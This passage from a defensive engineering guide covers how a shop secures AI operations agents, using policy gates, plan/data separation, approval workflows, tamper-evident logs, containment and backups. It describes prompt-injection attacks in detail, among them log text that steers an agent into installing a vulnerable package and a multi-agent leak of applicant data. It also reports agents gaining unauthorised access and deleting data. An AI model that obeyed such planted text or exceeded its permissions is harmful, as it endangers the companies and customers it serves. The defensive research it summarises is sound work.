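The pressure to grant an agent broad access is strongest during an incident that nobody foresaw. AWS warns that an agent with too little access may miss a cause in the supporting infrastructure, such as a network component or a shared database. Suppose the shop's checkout fails because of a fault in a load balancer that no one listed among the checkout's resources. The agent finds nothing wrong with the parts it can see. To get orders working again quickly, an engineer may well give the agent access to everything, and may forget to remove that access afterwards. Neither research team measured how often this happens.

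A narrow limit can also block a repair that the agent has correctly identified, as happened with the deleted firewall rule in Takayama's test. An engineer would have had to restore the rule by hand, which is slower during an outage but safer than giving the agent general permission to change firewall rules.

A company can prepare for such cases by creating an emergency role in advance that a named engineer must activate and that expires automatically after an hour. If the agent needs the same extra permission in several incidents, the company can add it to the agent's normal role. DelegateGuard records why it refused each request, so an engineer can see which permission was missing instead of granting all of them.

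## Checking each action outside the model

A role can't distinguish a safe package version from a vulnerable one, so software has to examine each change before it takes effect.

### The propose-commit split

In a *propose-commit split*, the model may investigate a problem and draft a change, but only separate software, called a gate, can apply or refuse it. Help Net Security attributes this design to a survey it doesn't name. The survey is almost certainly *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, which uses the same term and describes the same attacks.

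The survey expresses the gate as a formula. A proposed change, a, goes ahead only if

policy(a) = 1 and invariants(x ⊕ a) = 1 and integrity(E) = 1.

Here x is the current state of the system, x ⊕ a is its state after the change, and E is the evidence the agent has collected. The policy sets out which changes the agent may make. An *invariant* is a property that must hold after every change, for instance that nobody can reach the shop's database from the internet. The integrity check covers where the evidence came from and whether the logs, metrics and traces agree.

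Such a gate protects only the properties that somebody has written down. It can also fail if the checking software has a bug or uses outdated information about the system.

The model must have no route to production that avoids the check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that can run code may call a tool's interface directly, bypassing the software that normally intercepts its requests. A credential broker is therefore a good place for the check, because an agent without keys can't do much by going round the broker. The check also has to happen before the action. Reviewing the logs afterwards may help the shop write a better rule, but the checkout service may already be down by then.

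A rule in the agent's prompt cannot block an action, although companies often treat it as if it could. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of agent instruction files in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no software enforcing them.

The survey bases its case for the split mostly on older engineering practice, and nobody had tested the procedure it proposes for a gated agent. Of the 28 records on language-model systems that the survey audited directly, only 13 concerned operational systems, and none demonstrated broad unsupervised control.

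In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) built and tested a version for office tasks. When the model drafts a request, a gateway adds the caller's identity and uses a secret key to compute a code from the complete request. The policy software approves that exact code. A separate program, the only one that can contact outside services, then recomputes the code and refuses the request if anything has changed. In 29 tests that assumed an attacker already controlled the agent's own software, this design refused all 25 forged or altered requests and accepted all four legitimate ones. Checking a request against the policy took about 15 milliseconds, while a model typically needs at least half a second to respond.

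### A package change, from proposal to rollback

Suppose the shop upgrades its database package from version 5.1 to 5.2, and checkouts begin to fail. The agent correctly concludes that the upgrade is at fault. With a propose-commit split, the repair would go like this:

1. The agent fills in a structured request with fixed fields: the service, the package, the current version, the new version, the reason, the log entries that support it, and the version to restore if the repair fails.
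2. The gate compares these fields with the shop's policy.
3. The gate applies the change to a test copy of the shop and checks the invariants. A test order must go through, for example, and the database must still refuse unencrypted connections.
4. If the change affects more than one service or would be hard to undo, the gate waits for an engineer's approval. This change affects only the checkout service, so it goes ahead.
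5. The gate installs version 5.1 on one of the shop's 20 checkout servers.
6. If more than 2 per cent of orders on that server fail within ten minutes, the gate restores version 5.2 and alerts an engineer. Otherwise it updates the remaining servers.

Only the first step involves the model. The request needs to be structured because ordinary software can compare a version number with a list but can't reliably interpret a paragraph of explanation or a long command.

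Steps 5 and 6 guard against problems that the test copy doesn't reveal. A change that is correct once complete can also cause trouble during rollout, for instance if servers running different versions write incompatible order records for a few minutes.

Companies usually write policies in a language designed for the purpose. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses Rego, whose rules a program called OPA evaluates. Its example is a rule that stops outside contractors from reading health data at night, so it refuses any such request from a maintenance agent during those hours. In plain pseudocode, the shop's rule for package changes might be:

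```
RULE for "change package version"
  if the service is not "checkout":                refuse
  if the package is not "database package":        refuse
  if the new version does not exist:               refuse
  if the request names no version to restore:      refuse
  if the software cannot complete a check:         refuse
  otherwise:                                       go to the invariant tests
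```

The check should also refuse any call to a tool that has no rule. Otherwise, any tool added later will work without checks until somebody writes a rule for it.

A refusal is more useful if it includes a reason and a safe alternative, such as saving the change as a draft for an engineer. When Ma and Schmid added such suggestions to refusals, their agent completed 86 per cent of 50 sampled tasks under attack, up from 70 per cent, and no attack succeeded.

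### Permitted tools and permitted calls

Software for building agents usually lets a developer choose which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that this choice can't determine whether a particular call is acceptable. For example, an agent can use the same refund tool to refund a customer or to pay a thief, depending on the amount and destination the model supplies.

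Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The aim was to find out whether each product, by default, checks the values in a tool call against a policy before making the call. All three limited which tools the agent could use, but none made this check. In common cases they did check the form of the values, so a word in place of a number might cause an error, but a thief's account number would pass because it has the same form as the shop's.

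Developers can add these checks themselves, as they can the limits that Dantuluri and Sundi found missing from LangGraph. LangChain, for instance, lets them add a step in which a person approves calls, and Stripe's customers can restrict what their key permits. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's own servers may make further checks.

In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing the bank account that receives a merchant's income, connected to a simulated payment system. A fixed request, standing in for a misled model's output, named an attacker's account. LangChain's normal process made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a gate he wrote, which blocked it because the account wasn't on the merchant's list.

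ScopeGate makes these checks in order:

- The policy must have a rule for the tool.
- Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on an approved list.
- An amount of money must be an ordinary number between zero and a limit.
- Where the policy requires it, the request must carry a key that stops a repeat of the same payment.
- Anything else gets a refusal, including a request that causes an error.

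None of 48 handwritten attempts to evade these checks succeeded. They included look-alike characters, invisible spaces and misspelt tool names. One of them had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as an amount. The prototype checked whether the amount was above the limit, and this value never counts as above it. A gate can have bugs like any other software, as Microsoft's missing check in Azure SRE Agent showed.

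In another test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised requests. Knowing the reason doesn't help an attacker much if it can't change the approved list.

ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless requests in a comparison test, but ten is too few to be reassuring. A gate that wrongly refused one harmless request in five would still allow all ten about 11 per cent of the time. One researcher also both designed the gate and wrote the attacks used to test it.

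The gate matters more for cheaper models, which a company may well choose for reading large volumes of logs. In a related experiment on 27 models, low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3 per cent of trials on average, compared with 18.9 per cent for the leading models. These attempts took place in a sealed test environment, so the figures don't measure how often real attacks succeed.

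The wording of the planted text had a large effect, as it did in the telemetry experiments. One model, Mistral Large, attempted the action in 2.7 per cent of trials when the text was a crude request for it, and in 45.9 per cent when the text described it as a necessary part of the task.

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. Companies could easily break this condition. If the shop keeps its approved values in a repository that the agent can edit, a misled agent can add the attacker's value to the list and then make a request that passes.

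### A downgrade that the policy allows

Payments are fairly easy to gate because a shop has one or two bank accounts and seldom changes them, so the approved list is short. Software versions change far more often.

Suppose a visitor plants a claim in the shop's logs that version 5.2 of the database package is at fault and should be replaced with version 4.3, which has a known security hole. The agent acts on the claim and requests version 4.3. The policy allows the request because the service and package are correct, version 4.3 exists, and the request names 5.2 as the version to roll back to. The test order succeeds because the old version works. Nobody has to approve the change because it affects only one service. Orders on the first server also succeed, so the gate installs version 4.3 everywhere.

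Every check worked as designed, yet the shop is now vulnerable. Staged rollout and automatic rollback catch changes that break something customers use, but this attacker wants the checkout service to keep working until they exploit it.

The other harmful remedies in the telemetry experiments would be easier to stop than downgrades, some of which the policy has to allow. A list of approved package sources would block a malicious source, and an invariant could require health checks to use encrypted connections.

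Ma and Schmid found a similar pattern. They tested their design in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, and four of 629 attacks succeeded. The policy permitted the action in all four cases. In three, the attacker had chosen the person or account affected, or the policy lacked some context. In the fourth, the agent performed a permissible action on the wrong object.

The shop could add three further checks, starting with *provenance*, a record of where each value in the request came from. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a delegation graph, which records who gave authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it went. They want software to consult both graphs at every tool call. The visitor's downgrade would pass a check against the delegation graph, because the agent has the authority to change packages, but would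 fail one against the provenance graph if the recommendation came from a username in a failed login.

Provenance is hard to use as a strict rule, though. An agent misled by the false diagnosis may look up version 4.3 in the official package registry and give the registry as its source. Software that records only the latest source would then miss the problem. If the software instead flagged every choice the agent made after reading a tainted field, it would flag nearly all repairs, since nearly every investigation involves reading logs. Provenance therefore seems more useful for deciding when to ask an engineer than for refusing requests.

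A version allow-list is simpler. If the shop lists only 5.1 and 5.2 as tested versions, the gate blocks 4.3 no matter how persuasive the diagnosis is. The attacker could still cause a needless change from 5.2 to 5.1, which is annoying but much less harmful. But somebody has to maintain the list, and it may not include the version the shop needs in an unusual emergency.

The gate can also look up the proposed version in a public database of known vulnerabilities. This takes little upkeep and would catch version 4.3. It would miss a vulnerability that nobody has published or a malicious release that nobody has noticed. It might also block a necessary return to the previous version because that version has a minor flaw, so the shop should decide in advance how serious a flaw must be to block a change.

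The shop's rule would gain these lines:

```
  if the new version is not on the approved list:        refuse
  if it has a serious known vulnerability:               refuse
  if the only evidence for it is a tainted field:        ask an engineer
```

The allow-list provides most of the protection here. The vulnerability check is still worth having because someone may discover a vulnerability in a version six months after the shop approves it.

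### Plans fixed before the data is read

A gate checks a request after the model has made it, so whatever the model read has already influenced the request. Some researchers instead try to prevent untrusted text from affecting which requests the agent makes.

Willison proposed using two models. A *privileged model* decides what to do but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, extends this design with software that tracks where the data goes.

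Suppose an engineer asks the shop's agent to count this week's tickets about failed payments and email the number to the finance team. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the engineer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the tickets, sorts them, counts the relevant ones and sends the email.
2. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the tickets.
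3. The quarantined model reads each ticket and answers whether it concerns a failed payment.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and keeps the labels as the program combines values.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The shop might forbid sending an email to an address that came from a ticket.

An instruction in a ticket to email the customer list to a stranger can't add that step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket. The ticket might still cause the quarantined model to give a wrong answer, so the count could be off by one.

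The labels matter when outside data has to go into a tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of planted text that changes a recipient's address or a file name. The plan stays the same, so only a rule about the data can prevent the harm.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect a system of several agents. In their experiment, a main agent had to summarise information on job applicants and send it to a colleague called Julie on Slack. One sub-agent read the database and another sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

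The database agent and the main agent both kept to their plans. But the main agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a plan with an extra step, which emailed the applicants' data to the attacker's address.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions and data, and the receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. If the shop's main agent passed a log summary to a repair agent this way, the repair agent could no longer treat a false diagnosis in the summary as an instruction.

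### Security gained and usefulness lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their designs with five models on MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running 949 attacks on each combination of model and design. They measured the cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a main agent delegates professional tasks to specialists. *SPA* (2026) tests another design that fixes the plan first, with and without checks on data flow.

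The table compares these results with Ma and Schmid's gate.

| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.2%, against 12.9% without it | 21.6 percentage points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.0%, against 12.9% without it | 24.8 percentage points fewer |
| Fixed plans with data-flow checks (*SPA*) | 0%, against 0.4% with fixed plans alone | 29.0%, against 53.0% with fixed plans alone |
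| A gate with an exact approval for each request (Ma and Schmid) | 0.6%, against 31.5% without it | 60.8%, against 70.1% without it |

The rows use different models and tasks, so small differences between them mean little. All four designs stopped nearly every attack in their tests, but fixed plans and data-flow checks reduced task completion far more than the gate did. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which also checks each tool call separately, reports a reduction of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use, similar to Ma and Schmid's.

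CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.4 percentage points. These models are probably better at writing a complete program before they have seen any data. But GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds for such a model.

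Their tests also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the near-zero attack rates look surprisingly good. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), however, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model when CaMeL's policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Without them, a fixed plan evidently stops some kinds of attack but does almost nothing against others.

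Researchers have been trying to reduce this loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* claims that its system, Randori, avoids it entirely while providing near-perfect security. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) drops the division into two models and tracks what data each action may use. Its system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, and only one attack counted as successful under the benchmark's scoring. In that case, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. These results are encouraging, but they come from office tasks and travel bookings, where the user's goal is usually clear at the start.

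### Fixed plans in open-ended incidents

Pasquini and colleagues object that such designs are a poor fit for open-ended incident work. An engineer who asks why checkouts are failing, unlike one who asks for a count of tickets, hasn't yet decided what should happen, and neither has the agent. It reads a metric, uses the result to choose a log, and chooses a repair based on what it finds there.

A plan can allow for this with branches, such as restarting the service if memory use is above 90 per cent and checking the database otherwise, but somebody has to foresee every branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. A plan for an unfamiliar outage could well need more.

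Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can also influence which branch of its plan an agent follows, although it can't add new steps. For example, if one branch installs an older package whenever the logs blame the current one, a visitor can trigger that installation by getting a complaint about the current package into the logs.

Data-flow checks can also hinder incident response. In the tests of SPA, these checks stopped about 53 per cent of runs before the agent could carry out its plan, typically because the plan used a tool's output in a more sensitive call. An operations agent does this whenever it reads the name of a failing service in a log and then restarts that service.

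*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a harder case, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so the program carried out the attacker's instructions when the policy checks were off. Separating the user's instructions from outside data does little to help when the user has asked the agent to obey that data, as in a request to follow a runbook or to do whatever an error message recommends.

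The objection therefore seems right for an agent that diagnoses and repairs unfamiliar faults in one continuous process. It is weaker for routine work. If the shop restarts the checkout service whenever its memory fills up, the plan is short and known in advance, and a metric triggers it. The approach also suits tickets, where a quarantined model could read a customer's complaint and return only the order number and one of ten fault categories, so the complaint's wording would never reach the agent that plans repairs.

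For other incidents, the shop can let the agent investigate freely, but without write access, and send any proposed repair to the gate. This gives up CaMeL's protection of the plan, so the agent may well waste time on a false diagnosis. But the shop would still refuse the vulnerable package.

### How reliable is human approval?

The gate sends some changes to an engineer, who will sometimes approve a bad one. A company should account for errors in approval, as it would for any other check. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* lists fatigue, time pressure, misplaced trust and unclear responsibility among the reasons approval fails.

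Nobody seems to have measured that error rate for operations agents. The survey found no study whose main focus was how people work with such an agent over time. Some studies asked engineers whether a diagnosis was correct or readable, but their answers don't show how often a tired engineer approves a harmful repair.

The share of harmful requests that engineers reject is a better measure of their reviewing than the share of all requests they approve. If the shop's agent makes 200 requests a month and one is harmful, an engineer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100 per cent, and one who rejects only the harmful request has a rate of 99.5 per cent.

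The success rate of these attacks depends heavily on the share of malicious proposals that engineers reject. In the telemetry experiments, the most resistant agent proposed the attacker's remedy in about 82 per cent of trials. If engineers rejected nine out of ten of these proposals, about 8 per cent of attacks would succeed. If they rejected only half, which is quite possible when a false diagnosis contains true details, about 41 per cent would succeed.

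The simplest way for an attacker to make approval less reliable is to influence the message that asks for it. If the model writes that message, it may repeat the attacker's false explanation or leave out a warning. The gate should therefore write the message itself from the fields of the structured request, and label the agent's reason as unverified.

An attacker who controls the agent's software might also change the request after someone has approved it. Ma and Schmid's design prevents this by tying the approval to the exact request, so an approval for version 5.1 doesn't work for version 4.3.

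According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash may also act on the same approval several times, even if each attempt uses a new single-use token. If an engineer approves two extra servers and the agent retries four times, the shop could pay for ten. The software that issues approvals has to keep its own count of how often the agent has used each one, and store that count where a restart won't erase it.

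A visitor who can trigger alerts can cause a stream of harmless approval requests before the harmful one. According to the survey, repeated requests with little information encourage people to approve out of habit. The shop can limit this by letting the gate decide small, reversible changes itself and by combining requests that arise from the same alert.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The survey recommends that engineers review a fixed set of information instead of a chat transcript:

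- the exact change
- the conditions that must hold before it
- the results of the automatic checks
- the plan for a staged rollout
- the conditions that trigger a rollback, and the steps it involves
- links to the evidence.

For the visitor's downgrade, the agent might write that version 5.2 conflicts with the web server and that version 4.3 resolves it. The gate's message could show that the shop has never approved version 4.3, that this version has a serious known vulnerability, and that the only evidence for the conflict is the username in a failed login. An engineer could reject that request in a few seconds without knowing anything about database packages.

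Longer explanations don't necessarily help. The survey suggests that junior engineers may be less able to spot a plausible error, while long explanations take up experienced engineers' time during an interruption. An explanation should therefore start with any failed check and the source of the main claim.

The survey also advises companies to record approvals, modifications, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately. The shop could also occasionally submit a harmful proposal, which the gate would never apply, to see whether the engineer on duty rejects it. A few dozen tests would give it a rough error rate for its own staff. If engineers approve a third of the test proposals, the shop should move more of the decision into the policy rules.

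## Recording, containing and undoing an agent's actions

Suppose an engineer approves a false diagnosis, and the shop's agent installs version 4.3 of the database package, which has a security hole. Checkouts work, so nobody notices the hole for several days. The shop then has to find out what caused the change, stop the agent from making more changes, and repair the damage. How well it can do these things depends on what it set up before the incident.

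### Tying an action to its cause

The cloud provider's log shows only that the agent's role installed version 4.3 at 03:10, not why. To tell a deceived agent from one that is working properly, the shop needs to know:

- which user or alert started the task
- what the agent had read before it acted
- which tool it called, with which values and what result
- which credential it used, and who approved the call.

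Cloud logs often don't identify the user who asked an agent to act. In an example from Teleport's *New White Paper*, someone asks an agent to list the company's storage folders, and AWS's log records the request under a generic name such as "agentcore-bot" instead of the person's name.

AWS customers can fix this with a *source identity*, a name that a caller gives when it takes on a role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the caller can't change the name during the session, and the name accompanies every action, even if the caller switches to another role. Customers can also require a name before AWS grants the role.

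However, the name alone can mislead an investigator. If an engineer asked why checkouts were failing and a visitor's text led the agent to version 4.3, the log would name the engineer, who did nothing wrong.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) separates the reason an agent called a tool from the source of the values it passed to the tool. In the paper's example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation because the airline's policy allows it and the customer confirmed, while the reservation number comes from the customer's request. In the shop, an investigator who asked only why the agent changed a package would find the failed checkouts and see nothing wrong, but the agent chose version 4.3 because of a username in a failed login.

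### Records of what the agent read and kept

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026 by Shah and Kathrotia of Google, proposes recording more than prompts and tool calls. An agent's software also moves text around between calls. For instance, it may summarize a long investigation and lose the engineer's instruction not to touch production.

Shah and Kathrotia want the software to write a record whenever the agent reads outside data, assembles a prompt, condenses its history, writes to memory, merges memories, acts, rolls back or delegates. Each record identifies the input and output text, with its source and how far to trust it. It also includes the time, the authority for the step and the results of any checks. The software writes the records because a model may misreport why it acted, and it stores them where the agent can't alter them. Each record contains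 a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so editing or deleting a record leaves a mismatch with the next.

With these records, an investigator could start from the package change and work back through the agent's diagnosis to the failed login.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their design in 240 controlled runs and deliberately introduced one of six kinds of fault into half of them. The faults included planted text with a false source and an approval the agent reused after a rollback.

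| Records kept | Faults detected | False alarms in clean runs | Faults traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| The proposed records, checked only by ordinary software | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The proposed records, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between each text and its source reduced the last figure to 48.3 per cent, the largest drop from removing any one group of fields. A company that can't record everything should therefore keep those links.

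The basic records need little time or storage. Writing one typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds, and a thousand occupy about half a megabyte. Storing full texts and running model-based checks require more resources.

Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to expose them, so the test shows that the fields suit those faults but doesn't show that they would reveal 98 per cent of real attacks. Zero false alarms in 120 clean runs is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing in production systems, and that an attacker might flood the records or steer the agent into an action that the software doesn't log.

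Old records can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes how, in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs of its models and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The earliest was in April, but the records had not triggered an alert before the review.

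### Why baselines for people misread agents

Security teams often detect misuse by comparing an account's activity with a *baseline*, a description of what is normal for that account. An employee might log in at nine and open a few dozen records. The shop's agent might make hundreds of requests within minutes at three in the morning to investigate an alert. A baseline built from employees' activity would flag this routine work. If the team loosened the rule to stop the false alarms, it might miss a thief using the same credential.

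According to Help Net Security, specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute advised companies in September 2026 to build separate models of agents' traffic, sequences of calls and access to resources. They recommended starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. The coverage cites no experiment showing that 30 days is enough.

The riskiest agents therefore run for a month before the company has tuned rules for them. If an attacker is misusing an agent during that month, the misuse becomes part of the baseline. The agent may also change during the month. AWS warns that new models, prompts and tools can change an agent's behaviour. It added features to its own operations agent on 5, 25 and 31 August and 22 September, so a customer who adopted each one immediately would not have had 30 days without a change.

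Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. This sequence can be normal for an operations agent, such as when the shop's agent looks up failed orders in the database and then queries Datadog. A better rule would raise an alarm only when the call goes to a service the shop doesn't use.

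Some rules don't need a baseline. From the first day, the shop can raise an alarm if its agent tries to delete a database or if someone uses the agent's credential from an unfamiliar network address.

### Stopping an agent on several fronts

Once the shop suspects its agent, the SANS and AWS guidance recommends taking four measures at the same time:

- **Cancel the agent's credentials and end its sessions.** The shop has to cancel the credentials for outside services such as GitHub as well as the cloud role. If it only stops issuing new ones, a thief can continue with an old one until it expires.
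- **Block outbound traffic.** A program that is still running on the agent's machine then can't send data to an attacker.
- **Disable the agent's tools and freeze its state.** This stops a misled agent from acting, and preserves its memory and conversation for investigators.
- **Restrict access to data and record more.** Investigators can then see whether anyone is still trying to get in.

An engineer will lose time looking up each step during an incident, so the shop should prepare a single command that runs all four steps under an account the agent can't modify. Stopping the agent can also leave a repair half finished, for instance with two package versions on the checkout servers. The staged-rollout software should therefore keep running so that it can restore the old version.

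The guidance also recommends *circuit breakers*, which suspend an agent automatically when it exceeds a limit. They react faster than a person, but a visitor might trip one deliberately by causing a stream of alerts. The shop's engineers must therefore be able to handle an outage without the agent.

### From the runaway loop to a rate limit

The accounting agent in Mandiant's report gives a rough idea of how much an agent can do before anyone intervenes. According to Churchill's (2026) second-hand account, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the agent was correcting a financial company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. A formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record.

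Help Net Security reports that the agent made more than 15,000 calls and spent about $50,000 in under an hour, which is at least 250 calls and about $830 a minute. At that rate, if an engineer had cancelled the credential after five minutes, the agent would already have made about 1,250 calls and spent $4,200. After half an hour, the totals would have been 7,500 calls and $25,000.

A company can work backwards from the loss it could accept:

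calls allowed per minute = acceptable loss ÷ (cost per call × minutes until revocation).

Suppose the company could accept a loss of $1,000 and needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and cancel the credential. At $3.33 per call, the limit is

1,000 ÷ (3.33 × 30) ≈ 10 calls per minute.

If the agent needs 40 calls a minute for its normal work, the company has to cut the time until revocation to seven and a half minutes or accept a larger loss.

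An operations agent's limit should often be a number of actions rather than an amount of money. If a shop could manage without two of its 20 checkout servers, and revoking the agent's access takes half an hour, the agent should change no more than two servers in any half-hour. It can read logs much more often. A rate limit can't make deleting the database safe, since that takes only one call, so the agent's role shouldn't permit it.

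A rate limit can also miss costs that build up slowly. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* cites an example from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, in which an agent's cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the hundredth turn because the conversation it processes keeps getting longer. No single request exceeds its limit, but many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars, so each task also needs a total budget.

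The limit must also apply to a thief who doesn't use the agent's software. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. That is over 1,000 calls a minute, four times the accounting agent's rate. A counter inside the victim's agent would have recorded none of these calls. The shop should set its limits at the service that accepts the credential, or at a broker that makes the calls.

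### What the shop can reverse

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or program undoing the action must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

The table applies this to the shop.

| What the agent did | Can the shop reverse it? | What may remain |
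|---|---|---|
| Edited configuration | Yes, if it saved the earlier version | The effects of the wrong setting while it applied |
| Installed a vulnerable package | Yes, by installing a safe version | A break-in that used the security hole |
| Deleted the order database | Only from a backup | The loss of orders since that backup |
| Disclosed a password | No, but changing it makes the old one useless | Whatever a thief copied or altered beforehand |
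| Disclosed customers' addresses | No | The disclosure |

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on a five-level scale of how hard their actions are to undo. Of the 203 tools they placed above the lowest level, 115 were at the highest, which includes any tool meant to send content to outsiders. These counts are rough, because only 75 of the 148 ratings that Sufi reviewed with an AI assistant matched the original draft. Most of the others were higher after review, so the draft may have made the tools' actions look easier to undo than they are.

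Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. If the agent edits a configuration file at three in the morning and an engineer fixes an unrelated setting in it at nine, restoring the copy from before three removes the engineer's fix. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring old copies lost later edits in their file experiments. Merging the versions kept later edits in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. The shop should therefore reverse only the agent's change where it can, instead of restoring everything.

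The agent's state needs cleaning up too, including any note in its incident history that version 4.3 fixed the failed checkouts. The server that runs the model may also keep intermediate results from text that the agent's software has removed from the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which these results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the server's stored results corrected all 25.

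A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already taken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may write the request slightly differently the second time, so the receiving service treats it as new. If the shop's agent was issuing a refund when it stopped, the customer could get the money twice. Before retrying, the agent's software should check with the payment service whether the first refund went through.

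### Backups that the agent cannot delete

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collected 137 cases of damage by AI agents. Deletion was the largest group, at roughly half the total (65 cases according to the text, 69 according to the chart). These known incidents can't show how often agents delete data, but they suggest that companies should prepare for another case like PocketOS.

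A backup is little use if the same credential can delete both the database and the backup. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends unalterable copies, and the shop could keep these in a separate cloud account, with different administrators and a backup program that only copies data out of the database. This also helps against human attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes a 2025 intrusion in which criminals destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware.

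With *delayed deletion*, the storage system hides a file the agent deletes but keeps it for a fixed period, during which an administrator can restore it. The agent's role must not allow it to shorten that period or erase the file immediately.

The delay has to be longer than the shop is likely to take to notice that data is missing. Losing the order database would stop the shop within minutes, but it might be weeks before anyone looked for last year's invoices. In Mandiant's investigations, the median intrusion in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days. If the intruders had deleted files on the first day, a seven-day delay would have run out before discovery in more than half of those cases. A 30-day delay is safer, though the shop must still be able to erase a customer's data permanently when the law requires it.

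The shop won't know whether any of this works until it tries. A useful recovery test would go like this:

1. An engineer restores the latest backup to an isolated copy of the shop, using an account that the agent can't access.
2. The engineer places a test order and compares the restored orders with the payment company's records.
3. The engineer notes how long the restoration took and how many orders are missing.
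4. Using the agent's role, the engineer tries to delete a test backup and to shorten the deletion delay. The storage system should refuse both requests.

If the shop makes a backup every midnight and the agent deletes the database at three in the afternoon, the restored copy will lack 15 hours of orders. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to an hour of orders at most, but the shop would still be closed during the restoration.
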